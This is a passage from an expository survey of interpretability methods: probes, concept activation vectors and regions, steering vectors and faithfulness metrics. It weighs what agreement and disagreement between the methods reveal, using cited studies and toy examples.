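If many concepts in language models needed curved boundaries, nonlinear probes should often beat linear ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of probe on 113 datasets, for tasks such as recognising spam, front-page headlines or the occupation of a named person. Three of the five (nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks) can draw curved boundaries, but logistic regression, which is linear, most often came first in the layer of Gemma-2-9B where probes worked best.

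*PoolBench* (2026) reports similar results for linear probes and small neural network probes in three language models. The same concepts were easy for both kinds of probe, and both performed near chance on the hardest concepts.

These studies suggest that analysts lose little accuracy by choosing a flat boundary in a language model, but they don't show that the concepts themselves have flat boundaries. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 training examples in a layer with thousands of dimensions. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary could easily separate the examples, and there may have been too few examples to fit a curved one well.

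Both studies report only performance. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted flat and curved classifiers to the same examples, so calculating error consistency would require only the label each classifier gave each example.

They also trained probes on SAE features instead of raw activations, but these gave the best result on only 2.2% of the datasets. One of their side experiments does help show whether a linear probe and a single SAE feature agree. It used sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and 25% of the labels seemed to be wrong, based on the majority vote of three language models. The probe and the feature were about equally accurate when measured against the corrected labels. But the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences, so it must have been less accurate on the others, and the two must label a fair number of sentences differently.

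### Equal detection, unequal steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding a direction for the same concepts. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection score in the table is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and how well the model still follows its instructions.

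| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, selected using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

In Wu and colleagues' study, the mean difference and the linear probe detect concepts about equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. They scaled both vectors to length one, added them in the same way and tuned the strength for each. The two vectors must therefore point in noticeably different directions for many concepts, although the study reports only performance. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding in image networks that a classifier can separate examples well and still fail to find the concept's direction. Similarly, using labels to select an SAE feature greatly improved detection but not steering.

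*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) measures agreement between methods, and its results seem to support the opposite conclusion. It compares mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs were almost perpendicular and others pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet the vectors in almost every pair affected the model's behaviour similarly enough to meet the study's threshold for equivalence. The study concludes that many different vectors can have the same effect.

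However, two vectors would also give the same result if both had little effect. That seems a real possibility for the most extreme pair, which concerned sentiment, because nearly opposite vectors should push sentiment in opposite directions. The equivalence also isn't general. In Wu and colleagues' steering tests, mean-difference vectors scored 0.239 and PCA vectors only 0.105.

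## What agreement says about trust

When a CAV and a CAR give the same answer about a network, the shape of the boundary probably isn't responsible for that answer. To conclude that the network relies on stripes, we also need to know that both methods are detecting stripes and that the network uses what they detect, and agreement is weak evidence for either.

The point about boundaries is fairly sound, because a CAR doesn't need the concept to have a single direction, so an answer that both methods give doesn't depend on that assumption. But the boundaries may differ less than expected, since a wide RBF kernel makes a CAR's boundary nearly flat. Accurate classifiers also often agree by chance, so error consistency, which corrects for this, is better evidence than raw agreement.

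In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it, or making it with another instrument, gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what one wants to measure. Two scales that both read two kilograms too high agree perfectly, but both are wrong. A CAV and a CAR can similarly share errors, because they use the same pictures and the same layer of the same network.

### Stripes on grass

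Suppose every positive example of "striped" shows a striped animal in a meadow, and every negative example shows a plain object indoors. The layer has two neurons. Stripes raise the first neuron's activation by 1, and grass, which fills more of the picture, raises the second's by 3. The positives are then at (1, 3) and the negatives at (0, 0).

The CAV is (0.32, 0.95), so it mostly represents grass. The flat boundary runs halfway between the two clusters. An RBF classifier has the same boundary here because, with two tight clusters of equal size, it labels each point by the nearer cluster.

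| Picture | Activation | CAV's label | CAR's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in a meadow | (1, 3) | striped | striped |
| Plain sofa indoors | (0, 0) | not striped | not striped |
| Striped sofa indoors | (1, 0) | not striped | not striped |
| Cow in a meadow | (0, 3) | striped | striped |

On new pictures from the same collection, both classifiers are 100% accurate, so nothing looks wrong. If all four kinds of picture are equally common, each classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, but they still agree on every picture, and their error consistency is 1.

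The class scores match too. If the cow output depends only on grass, every cow in a meadow has a positive sensitivity and lies inside the region, so the TCAV and TCAR scores of "striped" for cows are both 1. A reader would conclude that stripes help the network recognise cows.

Better pictures would solve only part of the problem, because even when the labels match, the network may not use what the layer encodes. The TCAV score does test how the network responds to changes along a fitted direction, but that direction may include more than stripes.

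### Classifiers that learn the surroundings

The meadow example is extreme, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found milder versions in ResNet50. They trained an ordinary linear classifier for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly labeled as horses. They then trained a second classifier with those pictures as its positive examples. Averaged over 148 concepts, the classifiers trained on mistakes recognized the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

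The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept. The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates how much, because the ordinary classifier selected the pictures, and a vector fitted to them will tend to resemble its own. Some of the false horses may also have been cows, which look a bit like horses. Still, images generated to match the CAVs support the conclusion. Those for "horse" contained grass or hay, and those for "car" contained roads. For "building", the CAVs often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

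Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier can use a concept's surroundings even when the concept itself is easy to detect. Suppose the neurons for stripes are separate from those for grass, and stripes alone are enough to separate the training examples perfectly. A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. If grass also separates the examples nearest to the boundary, putting a little weight on grass moves them further away and widens the gap. The classifier therefore uses grass, although this does not improve its accuracy. The proof covers linear classifiers, but an RBF support vector machine also maximises a gap, in the larger space that its kernel implies, so it probably has the same tendency.

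This weakens an obvious test of whether a network uses a concept, which is to delete the concept's direction from the activations and see whether accuracy falls. If the direction includes grass, deleting it also removes information about grass, so accuracy can fall even if the network didn't use the concept. Kumar and colleagues tried such deletions on text classifiers. The more strongly the concept correlated with the task, the more of the features needed for the task the deletions removed, until the classifiers were guessing.

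Kutluozen and colleagues found that a linear readout can work even on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. It also recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives. For CAVs and CARs, one alternative is an untrained copy of the network. If the two methods agree just as often on the untrained copy, their agreement isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

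### The melanoma concepts

In a medical case, Nicolson and colleagues decided not to trust their scores, even though the scores looked right. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for signs that doctors look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. They also fitted CAVs for a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders, none of which should matter.

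The classifiers for the medical signs were only 50–65% accurate with random pictures as negatives. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used pictures in which experts had marked the sign as absent. The classifiers for the irrelevant features reached 80–90%.

The TCAV scores were more encouraging. With either set of negatives, many scores were consistent across layers, and irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. On their own, these results suggest that the network works somewhat like a specialist.

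But among the CAVs fitted with "absent" negatives, those for opposite medical signs often had the most similar directions. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others. The researchers suspect that the shared negatives are the cause. Both classifiers can separate their examples from images without vessels just by detecting vessels, so neither has to learn what "regular" means. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

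A similarity of 0.11 is too low to show that the two vectors mean the same thing, but it is a good reason to doubt their labels. That doubt remains even though the scores were similar across both sets of negatives and many layers, and close to what doctors would expect. A matching CAR fitted to the same pictures wouldn't have settled it either. Fitting "regular" against "irregular" would be more useful, because the classifier would then have to learn the difference.

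The network itself can also mix two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures of shapes in which only triangles could be red. "Red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour plays no part in that class. Because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, the researchers think it probably didn't use colour. But a network could respond somewhat to red and still reach perfect accuracy.

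### Testing the tests of faithfulness

Some studies try to measure directly how well an explanation reflects what the network computes. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja show that such measurements can be invalid. They studied discovered concepts, which are directions that an algorithm finds without concept labels and scores by importance for each class.

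Kumar and Ahuja's approach requires a surrogate, a formula that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. An explanation is more faithful when these predictions are closer to the network's actual output. They argue that earlier surrogates were too complex. The surrogate in a method called ICE rebuilds the whole activation from the concepts and runs it through the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rebuilds the activation with an extra trained network of about a million parameters. People can't follow these calculations when they read an explanation, and neither surrogate uses the importance values that the reader sees.

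Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a simple sum over the concepts:

predicted class score = Σ (importance of the concept for the class × strength of the concept in the activation)

It then compares the predicted scores with the network's, both directly and after converting them to probabilities:

probability error = ½ × Σ |network's probability − predicted probability|

with this sum over all classes. An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

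To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with an explanation that is correct by construction, because it consists of the weights of the network's last layer. They then randomised the importances, and then the concepts as well. The table gives the probability error.

| Surrogate | Correct explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
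| SURF | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Only SURF gave worse results at each stage. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best with a completely random explanation, presumably because its extra network could learn to recover the classes from random directions.

The researchers then used SURF to test seven methods of discovering concepts, with five concepts per class, on the same image network. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest probability error, at 0.20. Three methods had errors of 0.88 or more, about the same as a random explanation. ICE's explanations predicted the network's top class 99% of the time but had a probability error of 0.63. Part of that error could come from scale, since importances that are uniformly too small flatten the probabilities without changing the top class. But the methods also ranked the classes poorly, with rank correlations of at most 0.37.

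SURF applies only to the last layer, and the study tested neither TCAV scores nor CARs. One could adapt SURF by measuring the strength of the same concepts once with CAVs and once with concept density, then fitting the importances the same way both times. The surrogate with the smaller error would lose less of what the network computes.

Even a sound measure does not settle what "faithful" should mean. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One criterion, sufficiency, tests whether the prediction stays the same when only the features named in the explanation are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the prediction changes when those features are removed. If a network can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its mane,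 the explanation "stripes" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that a reliable criterion can still measure the wrong thing, and that the right criterion depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, which has to state the real reasons for the decision.

### Tampered examples and altered pictures

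A concept set is small, so changes to a few dozen pictures can change the explanation. In the 2023 workshop paper *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge slightly altered concept pictures in ways that shifted their activations. After such changes, TCAV scores no longer showed stripes as important for recognising zebras, and in another test they made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs. The altered pictures also had some effect on networks they weren't designed for. Random noise in the concept pictures changed the scores too, so explanations can go wrong without an attacker.

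Schnoor and colleagues were concerned that the choice of negative examples is rather arbitrary. In a worst-case test, they manipulated a CAV to push the TCAV scores of several classes towards 0 or 1.

Neither paper tested CARs. But a CAR depends on the same examples as a CAV, so a tampered concept set could well distort both, and their agreement would then hide the problem. Using pictures from an independent source is a better safeguard than using a different kind of boundary.

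Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the robustness of CARs by altering the test pictures rather than the concept sets. For the digits, they made small changes designed to disturb the network's predictions as much as possible. The correlation between TCAR scores and the true shares was 0.99 with no digits altered, 0.97 with half altered and 0.90 with all altered. For the birds, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.82 when they replaced the backgrounds with random scenes.

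The bird test addresses the grass problem and is good evidence that the regions mostly reflect the birds. If the region for a feature such as a white breast had mainly detected water or branches, random backgrounds should have lowered the correlation far more than they did. The digit test is harder to interpret because the results don't include how many of the network's predictions changed.

Neither test includes TCAV scores for the same altered pictures. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare the 0.82 with TCAV's 0.52 on the original bird pictures, but TCAV's correlation might also have fallen only slightly on the altered ones. The tests therefore can't show that curved boundaries are more robust than flat ones.

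### Disagreement as a defect and as information

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, treat disagreement between explanations as a defect. They studied methods that assign importance to input features, not concepts. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had seen such methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents either used arbitrary rules to choose between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

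The interviewees cared about whether the methods named different top features, ordered them differently or gave a feature opposite signs. Different numbers alone didn't bother them, and 24 of the 25 said that one can't directly compare the values from different methods. By these standards, a TCAV score of 0.7 and a TCAR score of 0.9 need not be a disagreement, but the methods would disagree if only one of them linked stripes to zebras.

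*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more. This may make explanations less confusing for users, but, as with the global CAVs, agreement is poor evidence that an explanation is right when training was designed to produce it.

Other researchers see disagreement as information. *XALIGN* (2026) calls for tools that help people investigate why explanations differ, and *GRANITE* (2026) traces some differences to correlations and interactions between features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to compute the same quantity. It recommends checking that the methods explain the same output, comparing their assumptions and measuring their approximation errors before treating a disagreement as real.

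TCAV and TCAR scores don't meet this condition, because TCAV scores measure sensitivity and TCAR scores measure presence. The labels from the two classifiers do meet it, since both indicate whether an example shows the concept. Still, matching labels don't guarantee matching explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a similar result for whole models, which can make the same predictions but rely on different features.

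Suppose the analyst in the meadow example replaces half of the negatives with meadows that contain nothing striped. The CAV becomes (1, 0), the direction for stripes, and its classifier labels all four kinds of picture correctly. An RBF classifier with γ = 0.5 still labels the striped sofa "not striped", because the sofa's activation is close to the indoor negatives and far from the striped animals. This disagreement would alert the analyst that the concept set has no examples of stripes without grass.

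The most useful next check depends on the pattern of results:

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods are accurate and agree | The layer encodes the concept, or both rely on something that accompanies it | Test on pictures that show the concept without its usual surroundings, and the surroundings without the concept |
| Only the region is accurate | The concept needs a curved boundary, or the flat one is badly fitted | Refit the flat boundary with the solver used for the region |
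| Both are weak | The layer doesn't encode the concept, or the concept set is poor | Correct the labels, add examples and try other negatives, then refit at several layers |
| Labels agree but class scores differ | The network doesn't use the concept, the CAV's direction is wrong, or the concept is present but lowers the class output | Change only the concept in some pictures, then compare the shift in activations with the CAV and record the change in output |
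| The methods differ less than refits of one method | The fits are too noisy to reveal a difference, or there is none | Use more examples and average over refits, then compare again |

Most of these checks need only more pictures or another fit. The check that changes one concept and nothing else is harder. Pahde and colleagues could do it with date stamps and cartoon birds. With irregular blood vessels, someone would have to edit a picture of a skin lesion convincingly without changing the lesion's colour or outline, and a specialist would have to confirm that the edit had worked.
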